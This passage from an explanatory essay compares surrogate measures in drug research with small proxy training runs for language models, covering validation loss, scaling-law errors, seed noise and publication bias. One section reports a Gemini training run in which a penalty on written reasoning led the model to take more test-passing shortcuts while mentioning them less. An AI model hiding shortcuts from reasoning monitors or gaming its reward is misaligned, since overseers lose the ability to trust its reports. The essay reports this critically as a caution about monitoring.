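Rader (2007) attributed part of the harm to effects unrelated to cholesterol. Torcetrapib raised aldosterone, a hormone that increases blood pressure and can damage blood vessels. Cardiovascular deaths were more common among patients whose blood salts had changed more, as this explanation would predict. That evidence is indirect, since existing illness can also change salt levels. Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't show that raising HDL would have helped without the side effects.

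LDL has been a better guide for statins, the class of drugs that includes atorvastatin. Lowering LDL with a statin reduces the risk of cardiovascular disease by about a third, according to Tall, so a fall in LDL is good evidence that a new statin would help patients. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, by a quarter, but more patients died. The drugs differed in their other effects, which is why a surrogate that is valid for one class of drugs has to be checked again for another.

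### Equal loss and equal capability

Validation loss can be put to the same test. The counterpart of Prentice's condition is

P(capability | L, ψ) = P(capability | L)

where L is a model's validation loss and ψ is its training recipe. If this holds, two models with the same loss are equally capable, whichever recipes produced them, and a developer can choose between recipes by loss alone. Many researchers report perplexity instead, which is e^L and so ranks models in the same order.

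The condition seems to hold fairly well when the pretraining data stays the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with equal loss had equal capabilities even when they differed in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used that finding as the basis for a method of comparing architectures.

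Lourie and colleagues tried it on a question about normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a stable range. Developers can place these layers before each main block of the model (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The researchers trained both versions with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, using at least 128 hyperparameter combinations at each size. They plotted the models' accuracy on several benchmarks, including ARC Easy, against their loss.

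The two architectures fell on the same curve, so at a given loss they were about equally accurate. In Prentice's terms, changing the architecture had no visible effect on accuracy beyond its effect on loss. The researchers could therefore compare the architectures by loss alone, and pre-norm improved faster with size over the range they tested. But they could check the curve only on tasks easy enough for such small models, so they would have missed a difference in, say, difficult mathematics.

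A low loss at a small size is also informative only if the researchers have tuned the model well. When Lourie and colleagues tried four combinations of hyperparameters per size, they saw no scaling law in the losses. With 64 combinations they saw a clear but imprecise law, and with 256 the law was accurate. Small models need this much tuning because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the lowest achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

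Predicting the loss at much larger sizes remained difficult. When the researchers fitted a separate irreducible loss (the E in the scaling law) for each architecture, the curves suggested that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm. When they assumed the same E for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. Small runs give little information about E because their losses are still far above it. So a developer can have a valid surrogate without knowing what its value will be in the target run.

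Even when the training data is fixed, models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently on later tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Liu and colleagues (2023), who used simplified datasets on which a model can reach the lowest possible loss. They found that training beyond that point, enlarging the model or changing the training algorithm could improve performance on later tasks without lowering the loss further. Large language models seldom get near their lowest possible loss, so this may rarely matter in practice.

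The comparison of optimizers by Wen, Hall and colleagues is weaker evidence of another exception. Some optimizers gave a slightly lower loss at 1.2 billion parameters without better benchmark results, but the differences in loss were so small that noise in the benchmarks could have hidden any benefit.

### Why changing the data breaks the link

Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model because, they argue, loss no longer indicates capability once the data changes. One reason is that validation loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have little to do with any particular ability.

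Suppose that 98% of the tokens in a validation text are ordinary words with an average loss of 2, and the other 2% are steps in mathematical arguments with an average loss of 3. The overall loss is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 3 = 2.02. A developer tries two changes to the data (the numbers are invented):

| | Loss on ordinary words | Loss on mathematical steps | Overall loss | Typical probability of the correct step |
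|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.02 | 5% |
| More news articles | 1.98 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5% |
| More mathematics text | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 14% |

The last column is e^(−loss). Both changes lower the overall loss by the same amount, but only the mathematics text makes the model much better at mathematics. Models trained on the same data probably learn things in a similar order, so their losses on ordinary words and on mathematical steps fall together. When the data changes, these losses can move separately.

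This limitation is serious because choosing data is one of the most common uses of proxy runs. Olmo's developers and *DataDecide* partly avoid it by calculating scores from the probability of a correct answer, which leaves out the ordinary words.

Comparing datasets by overall loss also requires using the same validation text for all of them, and the choice of text can affect the conclusion. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined models from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, some trained on the web collection C4 and others on a mixed collection called RedPajama. They plotted benchmark scores against loss on two validation texts, C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

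On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions, the RedPajama models appeared better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models appeared better when it was measured on code. Changing the validation text changed the loss but not the benchmark scores, so a developer who forecast scores from loss could prefer either dataset, depending on the validation text.

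### From loss to benchmark scores

Even with one dataset and one validation text, a benchmark score may not improve steadily as loss falls. Researchers who forecast scores often assume a relationship such as

score = p × e^(qL) + r

and fit p, q and r to small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho call this linear scaling, because the score is a straight-line function of e^(qL). They went through the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used and found a close fit on 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, went up and then down, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly, as in emergence.

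The pattern for one task could also differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the models from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in the *DataDecide* models. The two projects had set up the test differently, for example by using different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ scores showed no trend in *DataDecide*, apparently because the models were too similar in loss. They did show one in the models from Gadre and colleagues, which covered a wider range of losses.

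The 39% measures how often one simple formula fits in one set of models and tasks. It doesn't mean that developers who rely on small models choose the wrong recipe 61% of the time. If scores jump suddenly at a certain loss, the formula fits badly, but the recipe with the lower loss may still score higher. The finding is more worrying for a developer who needs to predict the target model's score, or who cares about one task and can't average over many.

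Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether loss and other measurements taken before fine-tuning could identify which of two models would perform better after it. They made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters by continuing its pretraining for 100 billion tokens with different mixtures of sources, filtering and training objectives. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, some to fill in hidden stretches of text, and some to do both. The researchers then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and checked the measurements against the results for all 1,225 pairs.

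| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense questions | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden stretches of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with retrieved documents, given five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Ordinary perplexity identified the better model less often than chance, so a developer would have done better to choose the model with the higher perplexity. This resembles the surrogate paradox. Lower perplexity usually goes with better models, but some of these changes seem to have raised perplexity while improving the results after fine-tuning. Training a model to fill gaps in text is a likely example, since it leaves less time for learning to predict the next token, and earlier research had found that it helps with fine-tuning.

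The variants differed in both data and objective, so this result doesn't contradict the findings with fixed data. It also wasn't a test of models with equal loss, and it doesn't show that perplexity usually ranks recipes backwards. A set of variants that all predicted the next token might have given a different result.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five measurements, which raised the accuracy to between 73% and 75%. The classifier was right about 90% of the time for the pairs whose results differed most and about half the time for those whose results were closest. A developer could therefore use it to discard poor candidates but not to choose among the last few.

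The retrieved-document score was probably more useful than perplexity because it resembles what the models had to do after fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues extended this idea to tasks that some models cannot solve at all. They give a model a solution written by an expert (in most of their tests, a stronger language model) and have it predict each next token. A model that cannot solve the problem alone may still predict a crucial step from the steps before it.

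Patel and colleagues use these predictions to calculate measures such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model is. They average each measure over the solution in several ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens, which produces 80 measures in total. They then find the combination that best ranks models on tasks with known scores, and use it on new tasks.

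They tested the method on 18 models from six families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. In each round, they fitted the combination to four benchmarks and tested it on the other two. Its rank correlation with the real scores averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. If the scores are normally distributed, these correlations correspond to decision accuracies of about 81% and 62%. The best single measure reached 0.54, so most of the improvement over web-text loss came from combining several measures.

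The low figure for loss is unsurprising, because the models differed in their training data and in their training after pretraining. The 0.81 may be somewhat too high, because in each round Patel and colleagues fitted the combination to 60% of the models and then tested it on all 18, including the ones used for fitting, though on different benchmarks.

With small models, the approach also ranked the 25 corpora from *DataDecide* as well as ordinary benchmark scores did, using roughly 10,000 times less compute. In a third test, measures from early in a training run predicted accuracy after 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of other methods. When a surrogate is closer to the desired ability, a change in the recipe has fewer ways to affect one without the other.

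### Training a model to improve the surrogate

A surrogate can work well until someone starts to optimise it. Suppose a coding benchmark rewards both real skill and shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A model's score is

score = skill + shortcuts

and its usefulness to programmers is

usefulness = skill − 0.5 × shortcuts

because code that only appears to work wastes their time. Among existing models, let skill have a standard deviation of 1 and shortcuts one of 0.3, with no relation between them (all invented). The correlation between score and usefulness is then

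(1 − 0.5 × 0.3²) / √((1 + 0.3²)(1 + 0.5² × 0.3²)) ≈ 0.90

This is an excellent surrogate for choosing among existing models. By the formula for the best of N candidates, the top scorer among 100 models should be about 2.3 standard deviations more useful than the average model.

If a developer trains a model directly to raise its score, and shortcuts are easier to learn than skill, training might add 1 unit of skill and 4 units of shortcuts. The score would rise by 5, but usefulness would fall by 1 (1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1). The correlation of 0.90 didn't predict this because it came from models that varied little in how much they used shortcuts. Training can create combinations of skill and shortcuts that don't exist among the candidates a developer could otherwise choose from.

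Searching through many training recipes can inflate a benchmark score, though less directly than training on the score can. A search over data mixtures, for example, can favour text that resembles the benchmark's answers. The risk is greater with automated researchers, which adjust their methods after every score.

Google observed one case of training weakening a surrogate. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is taking shortcuts to earn a better grade in training. The shortcuts a model discusses openly are a surrogate for the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the written reasoning.

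During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common, while features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Use of the vocabulary therefore fell much faster than the number of mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the model's descriptions of them used fewer or vaguer words. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

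In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the vocabulary stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from a single comparison. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Although the run was small and not part of any production model, it was not a proxy run, because Google had not set it up to predict the result of a larger one. Google analysed it afterwards to estimate what the penalty had done. The run is evidence about what happens when developers train against a surrogate at any size, but it can't be used to estimate how often proxy runs mislead.

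Developers can protect themselves by keeping some measurements out of the search, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did with their simulated conversations. If the score used in the search improves and the separate one doesn't, the method probably raises the surrogate without improving what it stands for. The check stops being useful if a developer keeps revising a recipe until it passes, because the developer is then optimising the separate measurement too.

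## Chance findings, weak comparisons and unpublished failures

Suppose twenty laboratories each test a useless drug in a few mice. One gets a good result by luck and publishes it, and the other nineteen publish nothing. When the drug fails in patients, mice will look like a poor guide to people, although nineteen of the twenty experiments correctly showed no benefit. Published results can mislead in this way even when the test predicts well, and the same is true of small training runs.

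### ALS drugs retested in mice

By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that lengthened the lives of mice with ALS. Only one drug, riluzole, had helped patients, extending their lives by perhaps two months. The ALS Therapy Development Institute had tested more than 70 drugs on the standard ALS mouse and found no significant effect from any of them, including several that other laboratories had reported as successes.

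The institute's researchers, Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008), in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, tried to explain the difference. They retested eight of the published drugs with at least 24 mice in each group. In nearly every experiment, each treated mouse had a sibling of the same sex in the control group. Five of the results were:

| Drug | Mice per group, original studies | Longer survival, original studies | Mice per group, retest | Longer survival, retest |
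|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 24–28 | 49% | 40 | 1.9% |
| Creatine | 6–12 | 18–20% | 40 | 0.7% |
| Minocycline | 7 | 16% | 48 | −0.6% |
| Ceftriaxone | 20 | 11% | 63 | 1.0% |
| Riluzole | 8–11 | 9–10% | 40 | 2.0% |

None of the eight drugs significantly affected survival, although the retests had a more than 90% chance of detecting effects as large as the published ones.

Scott and colleagues tested how often chance alone would produce a difference in survival, using the survival times of more than 2,000 mice that had received no drug. A computer repeatedly drew two small groups at random and labelled one of them "treated". With four mice per group, average survival differed by more than 5% in 58% of these simulated experiments. Some of the mice had died of other causes, such as infections, and a few had lost copies of the faulty gene and so lived much longer. Leaving out both kinds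 reduced the figure to 36%, and matching siblings reduced it to 30%.

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer. If survival times have a standard deviation of σ and each group has n mice, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/n)

Mice that died of ALS lived for 134 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. With four mice per group, the difference between two groups' average lifespans has a standard error of 7.1 days, so chance alone should produce a difference of at least 5% (6.7 days) about a third of the time. With 24 mice per group, the standard error falls to 2.9 days, and chance should produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.

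About 60% of the published experiments used five to ten mice per group. Of 81 published effects, 69 were no larger than differences the simulation could produce without any drug. Some of the 69 may still be real, since a small experiment can't distinguish a modest benefit from chance.

Using less variable mice also reduces the number needed to detect an effect. *Optimised and Rapid Pre-clinical Screening in the SOD1G93A Transgenic Mouse Model* describes a strain whose survival times have a standard deviation of about 6 days. Detecting a 10% difference takes 7 of these mice per group, compared with 17 of the usual ones.

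The retests are good evidence that the published successes were mostly noise, but they don't establish that the mouse is a good model. Their results match the human trials of celecoxib, creatine and minocycline, which all failed in patients. This could be because the mouse predicts well when researchers use it properly, or because it is too ill for any drug to help. Riluzole, the one drug that works in people, had no detectable effect in the retest, which fits the second explanation. But Scott and colleagues point out that if riluzole helps mice as little as it helps people, even groups of more than 50 would be too small to show it.

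### Randomisation and blinding

Larger groups don't help if researchers handle the treated and control animals differently. They may pick healthier animals for the drug, look after them better, measure their infarcts in the drug's favour, or exclude animals that do badly. Van der Worp and colleagues describe a drug that makes tumours grow faster and so weakens the animals. If researchers exclude every animal that dies of a lung infection, they may remove the ones with the largest tumours and hide the harm. Random assignment prevents biased selection of animals, and blinding protects against the other problems.

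In the reviews of animal studies that van der Worp and colleagues collected, generally a third or fewer of the publications mentioned random assignment, and even fewer mentioned blinded measurement. Of 183 publications on multiple sclerosis, four reported randomisation and 20 reported blinding.

The evidence on how much randomisation and blinding matter is mixed. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* summarises an analysis by Bebarta and colleagues (2003) of 290 conference abstracts on emergency medicine research in animals or cell lines. The odds of a significant finding were 3.4 times as high in studies that did not report randomisation and 3.2 times as high in those that did not report blinding. The gap is less dramatic in percentages, because 252 of the 290 studies had significant findings. With that total, an odds ratio of 3.4 means that about 92% of the studies that did not report randomisation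 were positive, compared with 77% of those that did.

In stroke research, however, a combined analysis of 15,635 animals found no significant link between the size of the benefit and either randomisation or blinded measurement. The only precaution that made a detectable difference was hiding the next assignment from the person allocating the animals. Inaccurate descriptions of methods may have hidden other differences. When reviewers asked researchers what they had meant by "randomised", some said they had simply picked animals out of the cage.

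### Estimating what researchers did not publish

In *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement* (2010), Sena, van der Worp and colleagues examined publications covering 1,359 experiments on 16 stroke treatments. Only ten of the publications, or 2%, reported no significant effect on infarct volume.

They estimated the number of missing experiments from the pattern of the published ones. Precise experiments should give results close to the true effect, while imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. If imprecise experiments with disappointing results are missing, the scatter is lopsided. A method called trim-and-fill adds a mirror image of each unmatched favourable result and recalculates the average. Here it added 214 experiments, which would mean about one in seven had gone unpublished. The average reduction in infarct volume fell from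 31.3% to 23.8%, so the published figure was too high by nearly a third. The average for oestrogens fell from 26.7% to 11.9%.

Nobody has seen the 214 experiments. They are inferred from lopsided scatter in the published results, which can have other causes. Careless experiments, for example, may be both less precise and more favourable, although Sena and colleagues found no link between precision and quality in their data. The method also works poorly when there are few experiments. It detected no missing experiments for NXY-059, although reviewers of that drug had found four unpublished ones, two of which showed no benefit.

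Those two experiments are direct evidence that neutral results went unpublished, but two is a very small number. Sena and colleagues also cite direct evidence to the contrary from Timmer and colleagues, who followed abstracts submitted to a gastroenterology conference and found that basic science projects with positive results were no more likely to be published than the rest.

Unpublished experiments also can't fully explain why stroke drugs fail in patients, because a 23.8% reduction, if real, would still be a substantial benefit.

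Tsilidis, Panagiotou and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases*, looked for bias by checking whether researchers had reported more positive results than expected. They took 4,445 comparisons between treated and control animals, covering 160 treatments. For each treatment, they assumed that the most precise experiment had measured the true effect, and calculated each comparison's chance of detecting an effect of that size. These chances added up to 919 expected positive results, or 21% of the total, but researchers had reported 1,719, or 39%.

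The excess depends on the assumed effect. When Tsilidis and colleagues instead used the average of all the experiments on a treatment, they expected 1,450 positive results, which leaves a much smaller excess. But if favourable results are more likely to be published, that average is too high, so 1,450 is probably an overestimate. The excess also varied by disease. It was large for Alzheimer's disease, but for Parkinson's disease the 228 positive results fell between the two expected numbers, 202 and 254.

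This method can't distinguish unpublished experiments from selective analysis, in which researchers measure several outcomes or try several statistical tests and report the best result. Selective reporting could occur even in well-run experiments. Under the first assumption, the excess was about as large among randomised and blinded studies as among the others.

The median comparison used 16 animals, and small experiments exaggerate real effects when only significant results count. With eight animals in each group, a difference has to exceed about 1.07 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. If a drug's true effect is half a standard deviation, any measured benefit that reaches significance must be at least twice the true effect.

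### Stroke drugs tested in six laboratories

The NIH-funded Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN) ran an animal experiment much like a Phase III trial. *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial in rodents to assess treatment candidates* (2023) describes how six American laboratories tested six treatments in 2,615 mice and rats. Some animals were young and healthy, others were old or obese or had high blood pressure, and half were female.

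*Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network prevented bias. A coordinating centre that did no animal experiments assigned the treatments at random and sent the drugs out in identical vials. The laboratories filmed the animals' behaviour, and assessors scored the videos without knowing which treatment each animal had received. The network accounted for every animal, including those that died. It also set rules in advance for dropping treatments that weren't working. It dropped three after the second of four stages and two more after the third, leaving only uric acid, a natural antioxidant.

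*Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities* (2025) gives the result for the 687 animals in that comparison. The main outcome was an animal's score, 30 days after the stroke, on a test of whether it still turned equally to both sides. A randomly chosen animal given uric acid did better than a randomly chosen control 56% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 60%), where 50% would mean no effect. If the scores are normally distributed, the benefit is about a fifth of a standard deviation, far too small for a typical experiment with 16 animals to detect. More of the treated animals survived, but brain scans showed similar damage in both groups. Most earlier stroke experiments had measured only brain damage.

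Researchers don't yet know whether this result predicts a benefit in patients. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the SPAN investigators wanted more animal studies before any human trial because the secondary outcomes showed no benefit. The 2025 analysis, however, calls uric acid promising for human trials. According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, a human trial called URICO-ICTUS had already found no overall benefit. Patients whose clots doctors had removed mechanically did seem to benefit, but there were only 45 of them, and the researchers chose this subgroup after the trial.

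Other experiments run jointly by several laboratories have also tended to find smaller effects. *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* (Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues, 2023) matched 14 of them with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments. The single-laboratory effect was larger in 13 of the 14 comparisons, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. The joint studies also used more animals (a median of 111, compared with 19) and more often blinded the people giving the treatment (69%, compared with 24%), so the comparison doesn't show that adding laboratories reduced the effect.

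Careful experiments can give large, positive results. *Multicenter Translational Trial of Remote Ischemic Conditioning in Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes a blinded trial in which seven laboratories treated animals after a stroke by briefly cutting off blood flow to a leg. Two days later, 55% of the treated animals were functioning well, compared with 36% of the controls.

### Random seeds and shrinkage

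Comparing one proxy run that includes a recipe change with one that doesn't is like running an experiment with one animal in each group. Magnusson and colleagues found that benchmark scores from repeated runs of the same recipe could have a standard deviation of up to two points, even at 1 billion parameters. If a developer sees a 1.5-point improvement between two single runs, some or all of it could be due to chance.

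The answer depends on how large real improvements usually are. Suppose that the true gains from the changes a team tries average zero and have a standard deviation T. Seed noise adds an error with standard deviation S to each comparison between a changed and an unchanged run. If both are normally distributed, the best prediction after n comparisons with different seeds is

predicted true gain = observed average gain × T² / (T² + S²/n)

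Let T be 0.3 points and S be 0.6. With one comparison, the fraction is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36), or 0.2, so an observed gain of 1.5 predicts a true gain of only 0.3, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. The change still has about a 13% chance of making the model worse. If the same 1.5 is an average over four seeds, the noise term falls from 0.36 to 0.09, the fraction rises to 0.5 and the predicted gain is 0.75.

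Repeating runs means testing fewer ideas, but it can still be worthwhile. With enough compute for 100 comparisons, a team could test 100 changes once each or 25 changes with four seeds each. The formula for the best of N candidates gives the winner an expected true gain of 0.34 points under the first plan and 0.42 under the second. Testing ten changes with ten seeds each gives 0.39. If seed noise were much smaller, testing more changes once each would be better.

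Developers can also run every change once and repeat only the most promising ones. They should then judge those changes mainly by the new runs, because luck partly determined which changes looked promising in the first runs.

### Baselines that nobody tuned

A program calculates validation loss the same way whichever recipe produced the model, so developers need blinded measurement less than animal researchers do. But they can still tune one recipe more thoroughly than another. A researcher may try many learning rates for a new method and compare the best result with an old method at its default settings, which biases the comparison much as giving extra care only to the treated rats would.

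Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of each vary across reasonable hyperparameter settings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 20 settings will be about 0.93 points above the average. If a researcher tries 20 settings for the new method and one for the old, the new method should appear to win by almost a point, and extra seeds would make that false result look more certain.

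Weak comparisons have also inflated results in optimizer research, where Wen, Hall and colleagues found that many reported speedups came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Selective publication may have contributed, but these comparisons would have exaggerated the speedups even if researchers had published every result.

Developers can prevent the problem by giving both recipes the same number of tuning runs and deciding beforehand when to stop. They also need a rule for runs that crash, because discarding those runs hides a recipe's instability, much as excluding animals that died can hide a treatment's harm.

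### Scaling laws that others tried to reproduce

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws to see whether other researchers could repeat the work. Forty described how the researchers trained their models, but only 28 described how they fitted a curve to the results. Nineteen provided analysis code, and 17 provided the models' scores or saved versions. Most papers that gave the number of data points behind each curve used fewer than 50.

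Missing details make disagreements hard to resolve, though they don't show that a result is wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should increase the training data more slowly than the model size, in proportion to N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. A model 100 times larger would then need 100 times as much data, rather than the roughly 30 times implied by the 2020 result.

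Li and colleagues report that Porian and colleagues later reproduced both results by changing a few details, including how the learning rate rose and fell during training, which parameters they counted, and other hyperparameters. The disagreement therefore came mainly from how the researchers had set up and analysed their small runs.

The second set of results contained a further error. These were the Chinchilla scaling laws, named after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues used them to train. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance of model size and data in three ways, one of which was to fit a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data to more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the results from the positions and colours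 of dots in a published chart, then left out five outliers.

The original curve implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Its confidence intervals were also about 50 times too narrow. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 runs.

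Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their program had stopped before it reached the best-fitting curve because it averaged the errors across the runs instead of adding them up. The published formula also rounded the exponent of the data term from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates that term by about 13% for a typical training set of 100 billion tokens.

When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve, it implied about 20 tokens per parameter, matching the other two methods. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who followed the faulty curve would have trained a model about half the best size on nearly twice as much data. The mistake was in the analysis of the small runs, whose data supported the correct ratio.

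### Complete logs and published results

Li and colleagues surveyed published papers, so they couldn't count experiments that researchers never wrote up. Their findings are direct evidence of incomplete reporting, but not of publication bias. Some publication bias is likely, since machine learning researchers also have reasons to publish successes and drop failures, but that is an inference from incentives.

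Selective publication could have a large effect. Suppose many teams each test one change, with the same true gains and seed noise as in the shrinkage example, and publish only if they observe a gain of more than 1 point. About 7% of them would publish, and someone who read only their papers would not know about the other 93%. The published gains would average 1.3 points, but the true gains behind them would average about 0.26.

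A laboratory that runs all its own experiments can avoid this by having its training software record the settings and scores of every run, including the failures. It can then estimate how much to shrink the gains it observes, which requires results from the changes that failed as well as those that worked. The laboratory can measure seed noise by repeating comparisons of the same change, then subtract the variance of that noise from the variance of the observed gains across all the changes. If the variance of the observed gains is 0.45 and that of the seed noise is 0.36, the variance of the true gains is 0.09, which is a standard deviation of 0.3.

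Drug companies keep internal records, but researchers who review animal studies mostly depend on what other laboratories publish. *Progress in Using Systematic Reviews of Animal Studies to Improve Translational Research* (Hooijmans and Ritskes-Hoitinga, 2013) called for an international register of animal studies, which would at least show outsiders which experiments had taken place.

A complete log doesn't correct a badly tuned baseline or a fault in the fitting program, and it helps only if developers look at more than the best runs. Outsiders can't use it if the company keeps it private. AI companies may withhold their best recipes as well as their failures, because a competitor could copy a success. The published record may therefore understate how well some proxy runs work and overstate how well others do.

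## Testing a small-scale method against known large-scale outcomes

Even a laboratory that records all its experiments may not know how well its early test works, because it learns what happens to the candidates that pass but seldom how the rejected ones would have turned out.

### Good candidates that nobody sees

Suppose a company tests 1,000 compounds in animals and takes the 200 that pass into human trials, where 30 of them help patients. Two very different tests could produce that record (all the numbers are invented):

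| | Would help patients | Would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Test A: passed | 30 | 170 |
| Test A: rejected | 20 | 780 |
| Test B: passed | 30 | 170 |
| Test B: rejected | 120 | 680 |

With either test, 15% of the compounds that reach patients work. But test A passes 60% of the good compounds and 18% of the bad ones, while test B passes 20% of each, which is no better than chance. The difference shows up only in the rejected compounds, which the company never tries in people. If it tried 100 compounds that test A had rejected, about two or three would work, compared with 15 of 100 rejected by test B. Few ethics committees would approve such a trial, and few companies would pay for it.

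Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter because it explains a lot but nobody can measure it directly. A company would need hundreds of candidates to tell a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5, even if it could follow every candidate.

Selection also distorts comparisons between the available results. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* demonstrates this using simulated data with known true effects. The researchers started from a real review of amino acid supplements in pregnancy, in which blood pressure fell by about 24 points in animals and 4 in women. They then simulated two to five small animal experiments followed by a human trial with 107 people per group, under 648 combinations of conditions, such as the size of the effect in each species and how much it varied between studies. They applied nine measures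 of whether the species agreed.

The simplest measure requires a statistically significant benefit in both species. If a treatment does nothing in either, each result has a 2.5% chance of being a false positive, so both will be false positives 0.06% of the time. Another measure pools the two results, so a very convincing animal result can outweigh a human trial that found no benefit. When effects varied a lot between studies, up to 40% of treatments that on average did nothing in either species counted as successes under this measure.

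A third measure adds the two p-values but counts the human one twice:

p_animal + 2 × p_human ≤ 0.05

One of the more consistent measures was the sum of the animal and human p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. A treatment with p-values of 0.03 in animals and 0.005 in people has a sum of about 0.04, so it passes, although its animal result narrowly misses significance.

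None of the nine measures could detect that an animal test was useless once researchers had used its results to decide which human trials to run. In some simulations the treatment had no average effect in animals but a large one in people, and the human trial went ahead only if the animal result was significant. Nearly all these human trials succeeded, so the two species agreed almost every time by every measure, even though the animal successes were false positives. Selecting for positive animal results also exaggerated the average effect in animals, so a benefit could appear to shrink in people even if it was the same in both species.

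### Judging a test without the missing results

Scannell and colleagues argue that companies can still reduce their uncertainty about a test, and that even a small reduction can be worth a lot of money. They suggest judging a test by asking whether it reproduces the relevant biology, whether it scores candidates the way a clinical trial will, whether the researchers ran it carefully, and which drugs and patients its results should hold for. One existing checklist for animal models covers eight areas, including genetics, symptoms and the response to known drugs. An expert would need several weeks to adapt it to Alzheimer's disease, then a week or two for each rodent model.

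Evaluators should give their answers as numbers with a range, such as "a correlation of about 0.7, and probably between 0.4 and 0.8", which is more informative than "four out of five". Evaluators should also know how similar tests have performed. For example, projects supported by human genetic evidence are about twice as likely to succeed as those without it. To limit bias, Scannell and colleagues propose that people with no stake in the test define a good test before they examine this one.

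Cancer drug screening illustrates what testing a small-scale method against known large-scale outcomes might have revealed. For decades, researchers screened drugs in short experiments on fast-growing cells. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more, and researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rate predicts how well a cancer responds to cell-killing drugs. The screens should therefore have been informative about fast-growing cancers and much less so about slow ones. The drugs they identified did work best in fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias.

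This account is plausible, but Scannell and colleagues already knew which drugs had worked. Someone evaluating the same screens in 1970 might have worried about a different weakness. To address this problem, Scannell and colleagues propose retrospective studies in which researchers would design an evaluation using one set of old projects, then check whether it identified the good tests in a second set they had not yet examined.

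### Drugs known to damage the liver

A backtest applies a method to past cases with known outcomes. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (2022), Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues backtested a chip designed to show whether a drug will damage the human liver. The team included staff of Emulate, which makes the chip, and of two drug companies.

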